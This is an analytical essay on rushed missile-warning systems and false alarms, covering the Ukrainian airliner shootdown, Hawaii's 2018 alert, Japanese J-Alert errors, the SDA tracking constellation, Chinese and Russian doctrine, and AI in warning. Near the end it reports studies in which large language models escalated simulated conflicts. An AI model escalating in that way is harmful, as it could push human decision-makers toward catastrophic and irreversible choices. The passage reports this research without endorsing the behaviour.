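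Iran's civil aviation authority issued a factual report in July 2020 and a final one in March 2021. It found that the unit had recently changed position and that the crew had failed to realign the system correctly with north. This put its bearings out by 107 degrees. The airliner was climbing away to the north-west, on a course of roughly 310 degrees. The error turned this into

310 + 107 − 360 = 57 degrees

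so an aircraft leaving Tehran's airport seemed to be approaching the capital from the south-west. The operator took it for a cruise missile and tried to report it to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He then fired without the approval that the rules required.

In its final report, the authority called the misidentification an unanticipated error and concluded that precautions for civil flights had been ineffective. Ukraine's foreign minister called the report a cynical attempt to hide the true causes. Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents, said the report contained no hard facts or evidence. A Canadian forensic team published its own assessment in June 2021, finding no evidence that the attack was premeditated but holding senior Iranian officials responsible for decisions that had exposed airliners to danger, including leaving the airspace open.

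The misalignment is a plausible cause, but it does not explain everything, because it would have changed the target's apparent direction without affecting its distance, height or speed. The airliner was climbing steadily at about 500 kilometres an hour, which is slow for a cruise missile, and cruise missiles normally approach their targets at low altitude. Iran never fully explained why the operator overlooked these signs or why nobody noticed an error of more than 90 degrees. Its civil investigators also had limited authority over the military, whose actions mattered most. In 2023 an Iranian court convicted ten members of the armed forces and gave the longest sentence to the unit's commander, which placed most of the blame at the bottom of the chain of command.

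The Tor was a finished system that Iran had operated for more than a decade. The urgency came from the alert and the unit's move. After a move, a crew needed to check the system's alignment, for example by comparing an aircraft's position on radar with its known route. The requirement to get approval before firing should have caught the error, but the operator disregarded it when communications failed. Closing the airspace would have protected the airliner even if the crew had made the same mistakes.

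### Hawaii's missile drills

The false alarm in Hawaii in January 2018 came from the state agency that would have passed a real warning to the public. The military's warning sensors worked correctly and detected no attack.

North Korea's missile tests led the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency to begin a missile-preparedness campaign in April 2017. Its administrator, Vern Miyagi, later said, "We needed to get ahead of the threat." *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), a review for the governor, found that the agency had started siren tests and internal drills before it had a complete plan. The plan lacked, among other things, rules for announcing that the danger had passed or that an alert had been false.

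The agency also replaced its alert software in mid-December 2017 and gave staff only basic training, which many of them thought inadequate, according to Oliveira (2018), in *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*. It finished the latest version of its drill checklist on 5 January, eight days before the false alarm. It held six missile drills in those eight days, far more than is normal for such agencies, according to Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018).

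On the morning of 13 January, the night-shift supervisor decided to hold a surprise drill during the change of shift, when a real warning would be hardest to handle. The day-shift supervisor misunderstood who was taking part and was not there to oversee it. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presented the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, with the following timeline:

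| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | The night-shift supervisor telephones the warning officers, pretending to be US Pacific Command |
| 8:07 | A day-shift officer sends a real missile alert to the public |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels further transmission of the alert |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
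| 8:27 | Staff discuss sending a second alert to correct the first |
| 8:30 | The agency reaches the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for advice |
| 8:45 | The agency sends the correction to phones, radio and television |

The supervisor had played a recording that began and ended with the word "exercise" repeated three times, but it also included the sentence "This is not a drill," which was not in the drill script. The officer at the alert computer later said he had heard that sentence but not the word "exercise", and had believed the attack was real. His colleagues all understood that it was a drill.

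The software did little to prevent officers from sending a live alert by mistake. They used the same screen and login for tests and live alerts, and chose between them from one drop-down menu. The confirmation prompt was also the same for both: "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" Other agencies commonly used a separate system for tests, or marked test screens with colours or watermarks. The checklist added to the risk because officers operated the alert software in every drill, while they only simulated steps such as sounding the sirens.

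A screen that clearly warned that the alert was real might have stopped the officer if he had meant to send a test and picked the wrong item, but he would have confirmed the alert anyway if he thought a missile was coming. The FCC could not interview him and at first left open what he had believed, but its final report accepted that he had thought the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error and poor safeguards*.

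A rule requiring a second person to approve the alert would have covered both possibilities. Testifying to the Senate for the FCC, McGinnis (2018, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*) said such a rule would have prevented the alarm because only one officer had misunderstood. Hawaii's emergency management agency did not have this rule for every shift, and its software could not enforce one. The agency introduced the rule after the alarm.

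The officer's record also mattered. Oliveira reports that he had confused drills with real events at least twice before, and that colleagues had for years been uneasy working with him. Managers had documented his poor performance but left him in a position where he could alert the entire state. The agency dismissed him after the incident.

### Thirty-eight minutes

Staff in the warning centre knew within about a minute that the alert was false, but the public waited 38 minutes for an official correction through the same channels. A missile from North Korea would have taken roughly 20 minutes to reach Hawaii. Cancelling the alert at 8:12 stopped it from reaching more phones, but people who had already received it saw no change.

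Staff spent much of the delay phoning officials, counties and broadcasters, while calls from the public clogged the agency's lines. The governor could not post a correction on Twitter sooner because he did not know his password. No one had prepared a correction, so staff had to choose a message category and then write the message.

Accounts differ on why staff called FEMA. Oliveira found that they mistakenly thought they had to. In the DHS Office of Inspector General's *FEMA’s Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), staff said they had known they did not need permission but wanted advice because the first alert had been so serious. The consultation accounts for only a few minutes of the delay. Twenty minutes passed before staff met to discuss a second alert, and another 15 passed between reaching FEMA and sending the alert.

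The agency's planners had already pointed out that the checklist needed an all-clear message. Oliveira concluded that the long delay would not have happened if the agency had written one in the previous two months. The agency had practised the checklist 26 times, which made officers faster at sending a warning, but the drills stopped before the steps for ending an alert.

Urgency probably contributed more here than it did to the shooting down of the Tornado. The agency took on a dangerous new task, changed the software and increased the number of drills before it had finished the plan. But the missing safeguards were ordinary, and the agency showed afterwards that it could add them in days. Such mistakes also happened without a missile threat. The inspectors found that the city of Monterey Park, California, had sent a live message when it meant to send a test, using software that could not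 cancel the message.

The FCC recommended that agencies practise on a closed test system, require two people to approve major alerts, and prepare corrections in advance. It also advised Hawaii to stop using the words "This is not a drill" in tests, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Botched missile alert inspires broad FCC recommendations*. NORAD had opened a separate test system in 1980 after similar errors.

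### Japan's withdrawn alerts

According to CSIS, three days after Hawaii's false alarm, the Japanese broadcaster NHK mistakenly told its phone app users that North Korea had probably launched a missile and that they should take shelter. NHK corrected the message within about five minutes.

The alerts that Japan's government withdrew in 2022 and 2023, by contrast, followed real North Korean launches. They came from J-Alert, a national system that sends warnings through phones, loudspeakers and television. On 3 November 2022 the government warned three prefectures in northern and central Japan and then announced that a missile had flown over the country. It soon withdrew the announcement because the missile had disappeared from radar over the Sea of Japan and had never crossed Japanese territory. On 13 April 2023 it told people in Hokkaido that a missile might fall on or near the island within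 minutes. About twenty minutes later it said this was no longer possible.

In both cases officials had to predict a missile's path from the first part of its flight. If a missile breaks up, or radar loses it, the early prediction may be badly wrong, but waiting for more data could leave people no time to take shelter. The government defended the April alert by saying it had put safety first. A two-person rule like Hawaii's would not have prevented these errors, since a second official would have seen the same uncertain track.

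J-Alert had been in operation since 2007, so the withdrawn alerts do not show that Japan fielded it too soon. The pressure to issue warnings quickly came from the missile's short flight. Even so, the alert of 3 November reached the public at about 7:50, two minutes after the missile was predicted to pass over Japan, which would have been too late for people in its path if the prediction had been correct.

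## 2019–2026: The United States, China and Russia build new warning systems

The North Korean missiles that prompted Japan's withdrawn alerts were ballistic. Gravity largely determines a ballistic missile's path once its booster burns out, so a few good measurements are enough to predict where it will land. This method doesn't work against a hypersonic glider, because the glider turns in flight. A rocket carries it to the edge of space, where it separates and glides through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Russia put its first intercontinental glider, Avangard, into service in December 2019. In 2021 China tested a glider that a rocket had carried most of the way around the world.

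Gliders also fly low, which delays detection by ground radars. A radar can see an object at height *h* out to a distance of about

d = R × arccos(R / (R + h))

where R is the Earth's radius. A ballistic warhead 1,000 km up comes into view about 3,400 km away, but a glider at 50 km only about 800 km away. At 3 km a second, the glider would cover that distance in about four and a half minutes.

Infrared satellites still detect the launch, because a glider's booster is as hot as any other. After the booster burns out, the glider is much dimmer, and satellites in high orbit may lose track of it. Hypersonic weapons therefore make it harder to predict where an attack will land and to stop it, but have less effect on detecting that one has begun.

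Warning satellites have also become easier to attack. The American ones in geosynchronous orbit, about 35,800 km up, are few, expensive and always in the same part of the sky. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) calls them high-value targets and notes that China is developing directed-energy weapons, electronic warfare and other ways to disable satellites. The Pentagon is responding by spreading the work across hundreds of cheaper satellites in low orbit, so that losing one has little effect on missile warning.

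Satellites in low orbit are still vulnerable to attack. China in 2007 and Russia in 2021 tested anti-satellite missiles by destroying their own satellites there. GAO has also warned that lower satellites may be exposed to electronic attack from the ground (Minadeo, 2026, *Space industrial base stretched thin amid low-orbit satellite constellation shift, GAO says*). In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. A nuclear explosion in low orbit could disable many satellites at once, a common-cause failure against which having more satellites gives little protection.

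### What low orbit demands

The share of the Earth's surface that a satellite can see from height *h* is at most

h / (2 × (R + h))

One satellite can see about 42% of the Earth's surface from geosynchronous orbit but only 7% from 1,000 km. The satellites' views have to overlap, so covering the globe takes more of them than these percentages suggest. A Congressional Budget Office study that GAO cites found that four satellites in geosynchronous orbit, eight in medium orbit or 72 in low orbit would give comparable coverage of the globe.

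The lower satellites can see faint objects much better. A target directly below a satellite at 1,000 km appears about 1,300 times brighter than it would from geosynchronous orbit. But the satellite circles the Earth in about 105 minutes, so it can watch any one area for only about ten minutes before another satellite has to take over. The ground passes beneath it at more than 6 km a second, so its computer has to pick a moving target out of a moving background.

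Handing over the data is complicated too. A computer on each satellite turns the infrared images into a two-dimensional track. Laser links then carry the track through a network of relay satellites to the ground, where another computer combines tracks from several satellites into a three-dimensional one. All of this has to happen almost immediately for the result to serve as a warning.

### A new tranche every two years

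The Pentagon created the Space Development Agency (SDA) in 2019 to build this constellation, and the agency became part of the Space Force in 2022. Its motto is *semper citius*, "always faster". SDA orders satellites in batches called tranches, with a new one every two years, and relies on commercial products to save time. The satellites that detect missiles form the Tracking Layer, and the relays form the Transport Layer. The Pentagon expects to spend nearly $35 billion on the programme by the end of fiscal 2029.

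| Tranche | Tracking satellites | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Demonstration; launches began in April 2023 |
| 1 | 28, plus 4 for missile-defence demonstrations | Only relay satellites launched |
| 2 | 54 | On order |
| 3 | 72 | On order since December 2025; first launch due in late 2029 |

This method is defensible. American weapon programmes take about 12 years on average to deliver anything, and NORAD's slow 427M computers were out of date before they were finished. SDA's satellites last only about five years, so engineers can correct a design fault in the next tranche if they find it before the agency places the order.

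The timetable has left little time for such discoveries. SDA planned to finish Tranche 0 with a demonstration in late 2022, in which satellites would find an advanced target, such as a hypersonic weapon, without prompting and send its track through the relays. It later replaced this demonstration with a series of smaller ones. The satellites tracked a short-range ballistic missile throughout its flight, but an operator had to tell them when to record, for ten minutes at a time, and the recordings took several days to reach the ground.

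One contractor told GAO that its infrared satellites had gone into orbit without their onboard image-processing software because waiting for it would have delayed the launch. The first of them received the software in March 2025, nearly two years later. By then the contractor had received materials for the next two tranches, so it could no longer apply what it learned to much of their design.

### The audit of January 2026

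The Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded that the Space Development Agency (SDA) had overstated how ready its technology was. American agencies rate readiness on a scale from 1 to 9. At level 4 a component works in a laboratory, and at level 6 a prototype has worked in conditions like those it will face. In August 2024 SDA stated that its tracking satellites had reached level 6 before Tranche 1 began and level 7 before Tranche 2. But L3Harris was still demonstrating its first design in orbit. None of the other three companies GAO examined had demonstrated a tracking satellite in low orbit before those tranches began.

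The ratings were misleading partly because SDA treated an entire satellite as a single technology. One contractor rated its spacecraft's flight software at level 4 when the programme started and later had to do extra work on it, but a single rating for the satellite would not have revealed the problem. SDA also relied on the contractors' informal assessments. In July 2024 it rated the Tranche 2 satellites as readier than the Tranche 1 satellites, although Tranche 2 was further behind in design and development.

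Some contractors had also misjudged the work. In February 2023 SDA hired Raytheon to build seven more tracking satellites to improve coverage of the Indo-Pacific. By the end of the year Raytheon had asked to end the contract. It had underestimated the software needed, such as code to keep a satellite working on its own after it lost contact with the network. SDA replied that these satellites had never been part of the basic Tranche 1 plan.

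The audit also found that SDA had no schedule for the system as a whole. In June 2024, the schedules of both companies building the Tranche 1 tracking satellites showed that they would miss their launch dates of April and June 2025. A month later, SDA told GAO that launches would begin in April 2025 as planned. SDA officials argued that each tranche was an independent programme and that a single overarching schedule would undermine a structure built for speed. That argument is hard to reconcile with SDA's plan, which needs satellites from Tranches 1, 2 and 3, the relays and the ground system to work together before the constellation reaches full capability.

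Commanders complained that they knew too little about the warnings they would use. SDA has a Warfighter Council, where military commands are supposed to help choose the requirements for each tranche. Officials from three commands said its meetings consisted of presentations about decisions SDA had already made. Some agencies learned about the programme's progress from SDA's LinkedIn account. SDA's director was surprised to hear that commands found the process opaque.

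SDA launched the first Tranche 1 satellites in September 2025 before it had finished testing the ground system. Each satellite company supplies its own ground equipment, which must work with a central system built by General Dynamics. The company compared the result to railway tracks that did not meet. With testing unfinished at launch, engineers may find some faults only when the satellites are in orbit, where they can change the software but not the hardware.

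According to Breaking Defense's *SDA must be ‘more realistic’ about real risks in pricey satellite Tracking Layer effort* (2026), an SDA spokesperson said the agency "disagreed with the specifics of many of the report's assertions" but would work through the recommendations. The Pentagon nevertheless accepted five of GAO's six recommendations in full and one in part.

GAO used its own guides to good management to judge SDA, and those guides may give too little weight to speed. GAO also saw some promise in SDA's approach. But the disputed launch dates did slip, and most of GAO's account of the missing tests came from SDA and its contractors.

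### Clutter and false alarms

The Pentagon's test organisations doubted whether the satellites could follow dim targets from low orbit while rejecting clutter (sunlit clouds and other bright background), which can cause false alarms. Defence officials called this the most uncertain part of the Tracking Layer. SDA replied that its Tranche 0 contractors had demonstrated their clutter-rejecting software several times, on a range of targets.

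Those demonstrations probably revealed more about missed attacks than about false alarms. Having a satellite record a known missile launch shows whether the software finds the missile, but gives little idea how often it would falsely report one during months of watching ocean, cities and cloud. The Tranche 1 satellites will be SDA's first to watch continuously and report launches without prompting. By Turner's calculations, even a modest misjudgement of such background scenes can make false warnings far more frequent.

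Several contractors in Tranches 1 and 2 use the same supplier for their infrared sensors and clutter-rejecting software. This lets one company's experience improve many satellites, but a single error could also make several satellites report the same false missile. Agreement among satellites with the same software is therefore much weaker evidence of a real launch than agreement between a satellite and a radar.

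### The internal warning and the pause

On 16 January 2026, twelve days before GAO published its audit, the Air Force's own space acquisition office reached a similar conclusion. Bloomberg saw the office's unreleased report, and The Straits Times carried the story as *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects*. The office listed the constellation among the Space Force's "lowest-performing" programmes of 2025 and blamed production delays, problems integrating the software, and an approach that put delivery ahead of "assured performance".

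The report warned of a high probability that "mission-critical defects" would be discovered only after the satellites were in orbit, which could lead to cascading failures and extensive rework. Major General Stephen Purdy, then the acting head of the office, signed the report, as he had the Pentagon's reply to GAO in December. His office oversaw the programme, so it had little reason to exaggerate the faults. The report also called the programme revolutionary for missile surveillance and said that the contractors were addressing the causes of their poor performance.

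SDA had already stopped launching by then. It had planned to launch one group of Tranche 1 satellites a month for ten months, but after launches in September and October 2025 it ordered what it called a "deliberate pause". Its acting director, Gurpartap Sandhoo, said in Defense Daily's *Next SDA Tranche 1 Launches Likely In May Or June, Director Says* (2026) that a government shutdown had disrupted the second launch. Engineers had also noticed "a handful of things" to fix before launching more. When he spoke in March 2026, they had not begun building the laser network between the satellites and were about three months behind.

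Novelly (2026) reported in *Space Development Agency resumes key satellite launches after delays, watchdog criticisms* that launches resumed in July while Congress considered dissolving the agency into the Space Force. The pause of about nine months shows that SDA was willing to stop when it found faults, and launching in groups let it correct satellites still on the ground. But the 42 satellites already in orbit were relays, so SDA could learn nothing from them about the infrared sensors.

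A fourth launch on 10 October 2026 raised the total to 84 satellites, all of them relays, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX launches 21 SDA Tranche 1 data relay satellites* (2026). In September, Sandhoo hoped to have the whole tranche in orbit within six to eight months, according to Defense Daily's *Second Tranche 1 Data Layer Satellite Launch Weeks Away*. If SDA meets that goal, the tranche's last tracking satellites will arrive up to two years after the original date for the first, a gap as long as the interval between tranches. SDA ordered the Tranche 3 tracking satellites before any from Tranche 1 had flown.

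The American evidence therefore concerns delay and latent defects. No false alarm from the new American constellation or from China's or Russia's new warning satellites is public. For the United States this means little so far, because no operational tracking satellite was in orbit by the October launch. China and Russia keep such incidents secret, and the false reports from the American radars that watched Cuba in 1962 also stayed out of public view for many years.

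### The satellites in higher orbits

The existing American satellites still provide missile warning, which protects the new programme from the worst effects of being rushed. While the older system remains reliable, SDA can run its new satellites in shadow operation and correct them before commanders depend on them. How long this can continue depends partly on the replacements for the older satellites, which are also late.

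The next geosynchronous satellites are larger and more traditional. *Space Force's first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (Albon, 2025) reports that the first launch had moved from 2025 to March 2026 at the earliest. The sensor had arrived 13 months late, using up most of the spare time in the schedule. The contractors still expected to deliver the satellite by September 2025, but too many other launches were already booked for that year. SpaceWar's *Raytheon Hands Over Second Next-Gen OPIR Sensor for Space Force Missile Warning* describes the first satellite as complete and ready to support launch operations.

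A separate constellation in medium orbit is also behind schedule. GAO's audit of space suppliers, published on 17 November 2026, found that shortages of parts such as printed circuit boards had helped delay the constellation's first launch from September 2026 to May 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO Flags Space Force Satellite Supply Chain Risks* (2026). Commercial companies are buying many of the same components. GAO had also planned to study two other space programmes but left them out because their managers had not yet examined their suppliers in depth.

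Minadeo adds that SDA officials were still reporting delays from shortages in April 2026. More orders cannot fix the shortages quickly, because each new tranche competes for the same factories. A slower schedule might help the contractors deliver, though it would not by itself increase the supply of circuit boards.

The Pentagon planned to have two satellites in high, elongated orbits watch the northern approaches from 2028. OKDiario's *Northrop Grumman delivers a missile-warning sensor* reports that the budget request for fiscal 2027 would cancel them and rely instead on satellites in low and medium orbit. Northrop Grumman said its work was on schedule. If Congress approves the request, the United States will depend more heavily on two constellations that are still unproven.

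### Golden Dome and the test office

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a missile shield for the entire United States, later named Golden Dome. That May he said it would be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029. SDA is not part of Golden Dome but has offered to contribute to it. SDA plans to begin launching Tranche 3, which completes the Tracking Layer, in late 2029. Even without further delays, the warning constellation therefore cannot reach full capability by the president's deadline.

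The shield would also use missile warnings to fire interceptors. Trump's order called for interceptors in space that could hit a missile while its booster was still burning, well before ground radars could detect it. They would have to fire on satellite data alone, without dual phenomenology. A mistake might destroy a harmless space rocket or a rival's test missile, though this would be far less serious than a mistaken nuclear launch.

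The first large Golden Dome tests took place in 2026. Easley (2026), in *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, reports that they focused on software and new links between sensors and weapons. One was at White Sands, New Mexico, in June. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's deputy head, said that the locations and ranges were the largest the military had ever used for such tests. He wanted "to learn where failure is" and planned bigger tests over the following year, if Congress funded them. His superior called the first results very promising but released few details.

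Testing the links early is sensible, since GAO found that SDA had left much of this work until late. But a demonstration that data can travel from a sensor to a weapon does not show how often the data will be wrong. Measuring the error rate requires long trials and testers who will report inconvenient results.

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions. It reports to the defence secretary and to Congress, independently of the services that buy the weapons. On 28 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half, to 46 people, and ended its contractor support. He wrote in a memorandum that the office duplicated other work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. Some press reports linked the decision to the office's plan to oversee the testing of Golden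 Dome.

There is no evidence yet that the cuts have let a faulty warning system into service. The armed forces still do their own tests, and some of the work may have been duplicated. But independent testers matter most when the officials in charge of a programme have promised a date. It was the Pentagon's testers who questioned whether SDA's satellites could reject clutter, and with fewer staff their office can examine fewer programmes closely.

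### China's early-warning counterstrike

For decades China kept a small nuclear force and expected to retaliate with whatever missiles survived an attack. Since about 2020 it has built roughly 300 missile silos, along with infrared satellites and large radars that can warn of an attack on the silos. President Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a warning system.

The Pentagon calls China's new launch-on-warning policy "early-warning counterstrike". The reasoning behind it is the same as in the United States in the 1960s. China has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but its leaders would unknowingly break that promise if they launched on a false alarm.

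China has both kinds of sensor needed for dual phenomenology, but the Jamestown Foundation concluded in April 2026 that Chinese forces probably do not require both to confirm an attack. Its main evidence is the emphasis on speed in Chinese military writing. A 2020 military textbook treats rapid response as essential and says very little about false alarms. A 2018 survey of 904 technical articles on artificial intelligence found that Chinese authors worried mainly about missed detections. More recently, a Chinese military university praised a research director for removing security measures that slowed down command.

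Chinese engineers also want to combine data from many sensors into a single assessment, sometimes using AI. In a hypothetical case, satellite data might make an attack seem 10,000 times more likely than before, while the radars' failure to detect anything makes it seem ten times less likely. A program that multiplies the two factors would still rate an attack 1,000 times more likely than before. Under dual phenomenology, officers would treat the alarm as unconfirmed. If they saw only the combined result, they might never learn that the radars had detected nothing.

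The Jamestown Foundation cautions that outsiders cannot judge China's procedures with high confidence. A system that combines data could still include a separate check, and the Chinese military is unlikely to publish its rules for launching nuclear weapons. Chinese experts also know about the danger. In 2021, a writer in the military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to automate retaliation, and researchers at the air force's early-warning academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites. In 2024, President Xi Jinping joined President Joe Biden in affirming that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

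These studies mostly propose better technology. The Jamestown analysis found few proposals for rules that would slow a launch, such as requiring separate reports from each kind of sensor. Its conclusion is reasonable as a warning, but it rests partly on a lack of published evidence, which is weak support when so much about the subject is secret. China's practice could be safer than its journals suggest, or its officers could be less cautious than its engineers.

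### Russia's satellites and doctrine

The last of Russia's old Oko warning satellites had stopped working by early 2015, and Russia did not launch the first satellite of the replacement system, EKS, until that November. For most of the year it relied on radars alone, which left less time for a decision and no infrared data to help identify a false alarm. The military had new Voronezh radars by then, built largely from prefabricated parts, so it still had warning of missiles approaching Russian territory.

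By the end of 2022 Russia had launched six EKS satellites, fewer than it had planned. Russian officials say the satellites can detect missiles launched from submarines, which Oko was not built to do, as well as from land. It is unclear how many still work. Observers tracking their orbits have reported that some no longer make the small corrections needed to hold their positions.

Russia's warning radars have also become vulnerable to conventional attack. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Voronezh radar near Armavir, in southern Russia. The radar covered the south rather than the paths American land-based missiles would take, so Russia did not lose its warning of an attack from American silos. But in a crisis with the United States, Russian officers might have interpreted the damage as preparation for a nuclear attack.

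Russia's published doctrine gives warnings more weight than the Soviet plan of the 1980s did. A June 2020 decree listed the conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons, including the receipt of "reliable data" that ballistic missiles had been launched against Russia or its allies. The decree did not require that a warhead had exploded, or even that the missiles carried nuclear warheads. In August 2020, two General Staff officers explained in the military's newspaper that Russia would treat any attacking ballistic missile as nuclear because it could not tell nuclear and conventional missiles apart in flight.

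The 2020 text also allows nuclear use after an attack on facilities so important that their loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. These could plausibly include warning radars. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after the damage at Armavir, which is consistent with the doctrine because its conditions permit nuclear use without requiring it.

In November 2024 Russia revised its nuclear doctrine, keeping the condition about ballistic missiles and adding one for reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons that have crossed Russia's border. By contrast, the Jamestown Foundation thinks that China wants to detect cruise missiles and stealth aircraft mainly to shoot them down. Russia's missile-warning satellites and radars were built to find ballistic missiles, so much of the evidence for the new condition would have to come from air-defence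 radars. Crews using these radars have mistaken friendly aircraft and an airliner for missiles.

The requirement that the weapons cross the border gives officers some time to check, and Russia has not treated Ukraine's frequent mass drone raids as grounds for nuclear use. The doctrine does not define reliable data or specify how many kinds of sensor must confirm an attack. If too few of the EKS satellites are working, evidence of an American missile attack may come from the radars alone. Forden and colleagues estimate that this would leave Russia's leaders about 15 minutes.

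## 2020–2026: Artificial intelligence in missile warning

Since the first warning radars, computers have used rules written by engineers to separate possible missiles from harmless signals. American and Chinese researchers are now developing software that learns the difference from examples, using a form of artificial intelligence (AI) called machine learning. They hope it will reject more false alarms and give leaders more time to decide. But it could make errors harder to find, and the governments paying for it want it quickly.

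### What is in service, in testing and proposed

There is little public evidence of AI in working missile-warning systems. Hays (2026) notes in *On the Precipice* that American DSP satellites already recognised rocket plumes automatically in the 1970s. Hays describes the newer AI work as exploratory, with developers looking at ways to combine data from several sensors and to tell real threats from space debris and reflected sunlight. The Missile Defense Agency, which develops American interceptors, has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories from a cluttered background. According to Hays, the United States has made no explicit policy decision to use AI at the critical decision points of nuclear command.

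Other accounts suggest that the work has gone further. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists. Participants said that AI was already part of some nuclear command and communications systems, but the report does not identify any that raise missile warnings. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI has begun. They cite, among other evidence, that the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic work with the US government's nuclear weapons laboratories. The companies' agreements with the laboratories cover research and the evaluation of nuclear risks, so they are weak evidence about the use of AI in missile warning.

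Machine learning is better established in the analysis of satellite photographs than in missile warning. Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, writes in the Federation's report that American analysts already use it to do much of the initial sorting of images, because there are too many for people to examine.

Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, describes a Chinese state-owned missile manufacturer that began work in 2015 on recognising targets by combining data from several radars with machine learning. The Chinese air force's early-warning academy has reportedly used AI to predict the paths of hypersonic gliders. Saalman had to rely largely on technical journals, industry reports and the press, and often describes where AI might be useful rather than where it is known to be working. The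 Jamestown Foundation cites papers from 2017 and 2018 in which military researchers used a neural network, a program made of many simple calculations whose settings come from training, to combine measurements from several sensors and determine whether an object was a ballistic missile. Such papers show what Chinese engineers are interested in, but many such designs never reach an operational system.

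| Task | Known to be in service | Being tested or studied | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting plumes | Automatic recognition on infrared satellites | AI to reject sunlight and other false signals | Learned detectors that raise the first alarm |
| Fusing sensors | Highly automated processing of satellite and radar data | American and Chinese work on combining sensors with AI | Adding intelligence on a rival's nuclear readiness |
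| Classifying tracks | Computer prediction of impact points | American work on cluttered scenes; Chinese work on gliders | Telling warheads from decoys during an attack |
| Advising commanders | No confirmed AI use in nuclear warning | American work on faster decision support; Chinese tests of chatbots in military simulations | Predicting a rival's reactions and recommending responses |

Advising commanders is the least developed of these uses and probably the riskiest. Saalman cites studies in which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, tended to escalate simulated conflicts. One suggested reason is that their training texts describe escalation more often than de-escalation. Some of the best-known tests used models from 2023, so their results may not apply to current models.

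### The case for AI

Several Chinese analysts believe that AI could improve sensor data, distinguish real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time to decide, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Saalman cites a scholar at Dalian Maritime University who similarly argued in 2022 that more reliable early warning would reduce the danger of misjudgement. This prospect is attractive to a military that values a fast response, because waiting for a second kind of sensor takes minutes, whereas better software could reduce false alarms without any delay. China also has fewer old command systems to adapt than the United States or Russia, which Saltini and colleagues think makes it easier to introduce new technology quickly.

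Other Chinese experts are more doubtful. A former head of a Chinese research centre on internet governance warned that opaque AI in nuclear control systems could leave people unsure whether to trust its decisions in an emergency. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University warned that an arms race could force countries to deploy unsafe AI systems. Arms-race pressure also led the United States to open the radar at Thule before it was complete.

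Long is optimistic about AI in American missile warning. Computers already process most infrared and radar data, and AI could compare new signals with records of many earlier launches. Long considers the risk of a false alarm from AI "likely modest" compared with that from the existing semi-automated system. This is plausible, since hand-written software has mistaken the moon and sunlit clouds for missiles. But Long gives no error rates for either kind of system, and AI may do better on ordinary signals without doing better on rare ones.

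Blair's timetable gives warning crews about three minutes to assess a satellite's report, so software that assessed it instantly and perfectly would save about three minutes. If the president received all of that time, the time to decide would grow substantially, from about seven minutes to ten. However, radar confirmation would still arrive between minutes 10 and 15, because radar cannot detect the missiles until they rise above its horizon. A president called earlier would therefore wait longer for confirmation.

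Officers also use the three minutes to look for mistakes. In the first two minutes of a false alarm in June 1980, Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD and learned that NORAD had no sign of a launch. If AI shortened this period and the military gave the time saved to the next stage of the response, leaders would gain nothing and officers would lose their best chance to find an error.

### Written rules and learned detectors

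In this example with invented figures, a satellite scans the same area every ten seconds, and its software classifies each bright spot after 12 scans, or two minutes. The software uses the number of scans in which the spot appeared, *n*, and its apparent speed, *v*, in kilometres a second. An engineer might write a rule that reports a launch whenever *n* is at least 8 and *v* is at least 0.3. Anyone can read this rule, question the two thresholds and change them.

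To build a learned detector, engineers collect thousands of examples and label each one "launch" or "harmless". A training program compares the detector's answers with the labels and adjusts its settings a little at a time to reduce the errors. Suppose that training produces these formulas:

z = 1.5n + 2v − 10

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The second formula turns *z* into a score between 0 and 1, and a score near 1 means the signal resembles the launches in the training data. This detector has only three settings, so an engineer could understand it. A neural network may have millions, and an engineer would learn very little by studying them one by one. But the network can combine many measurements that no engineer could combine well by hand, such as small changes in a plume's colour and brightness.

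The engineers in this example have no recordings of attacks, so they train the detector on simulated launches. In a typical simulation, cloud hides the missile in three of twelve scans. The harmless examples are random noise and brief flashes of sunlight from water. Once in service, the satellite detects sunlight reflected from a long bank of high cloud, a pattern the simulator never produced. As the satellite moves, the reflection slides steadily along the bank.

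| Signal | n | v | z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical simulated launch | 9 | 1 | 5.5 | 0.996 |
| Typical simulated flash | 2 | 0 | −7 | 0.0009 |
| Unfamiliar reflection | 12 | 0.5 | 9 | 0.9999 |

The detector gives the cloud a higher score than a typical missile. The score shows only that the signal lasted a long time and moved, which nothing but launches did in the training data. It does not mean that the chance of error is about 1 in 8,000, as it would if the score were a probability. Testing the detector on another 10,000 simulated cases would not have exposed the fault, because the same simulator would have left out the same clouds.

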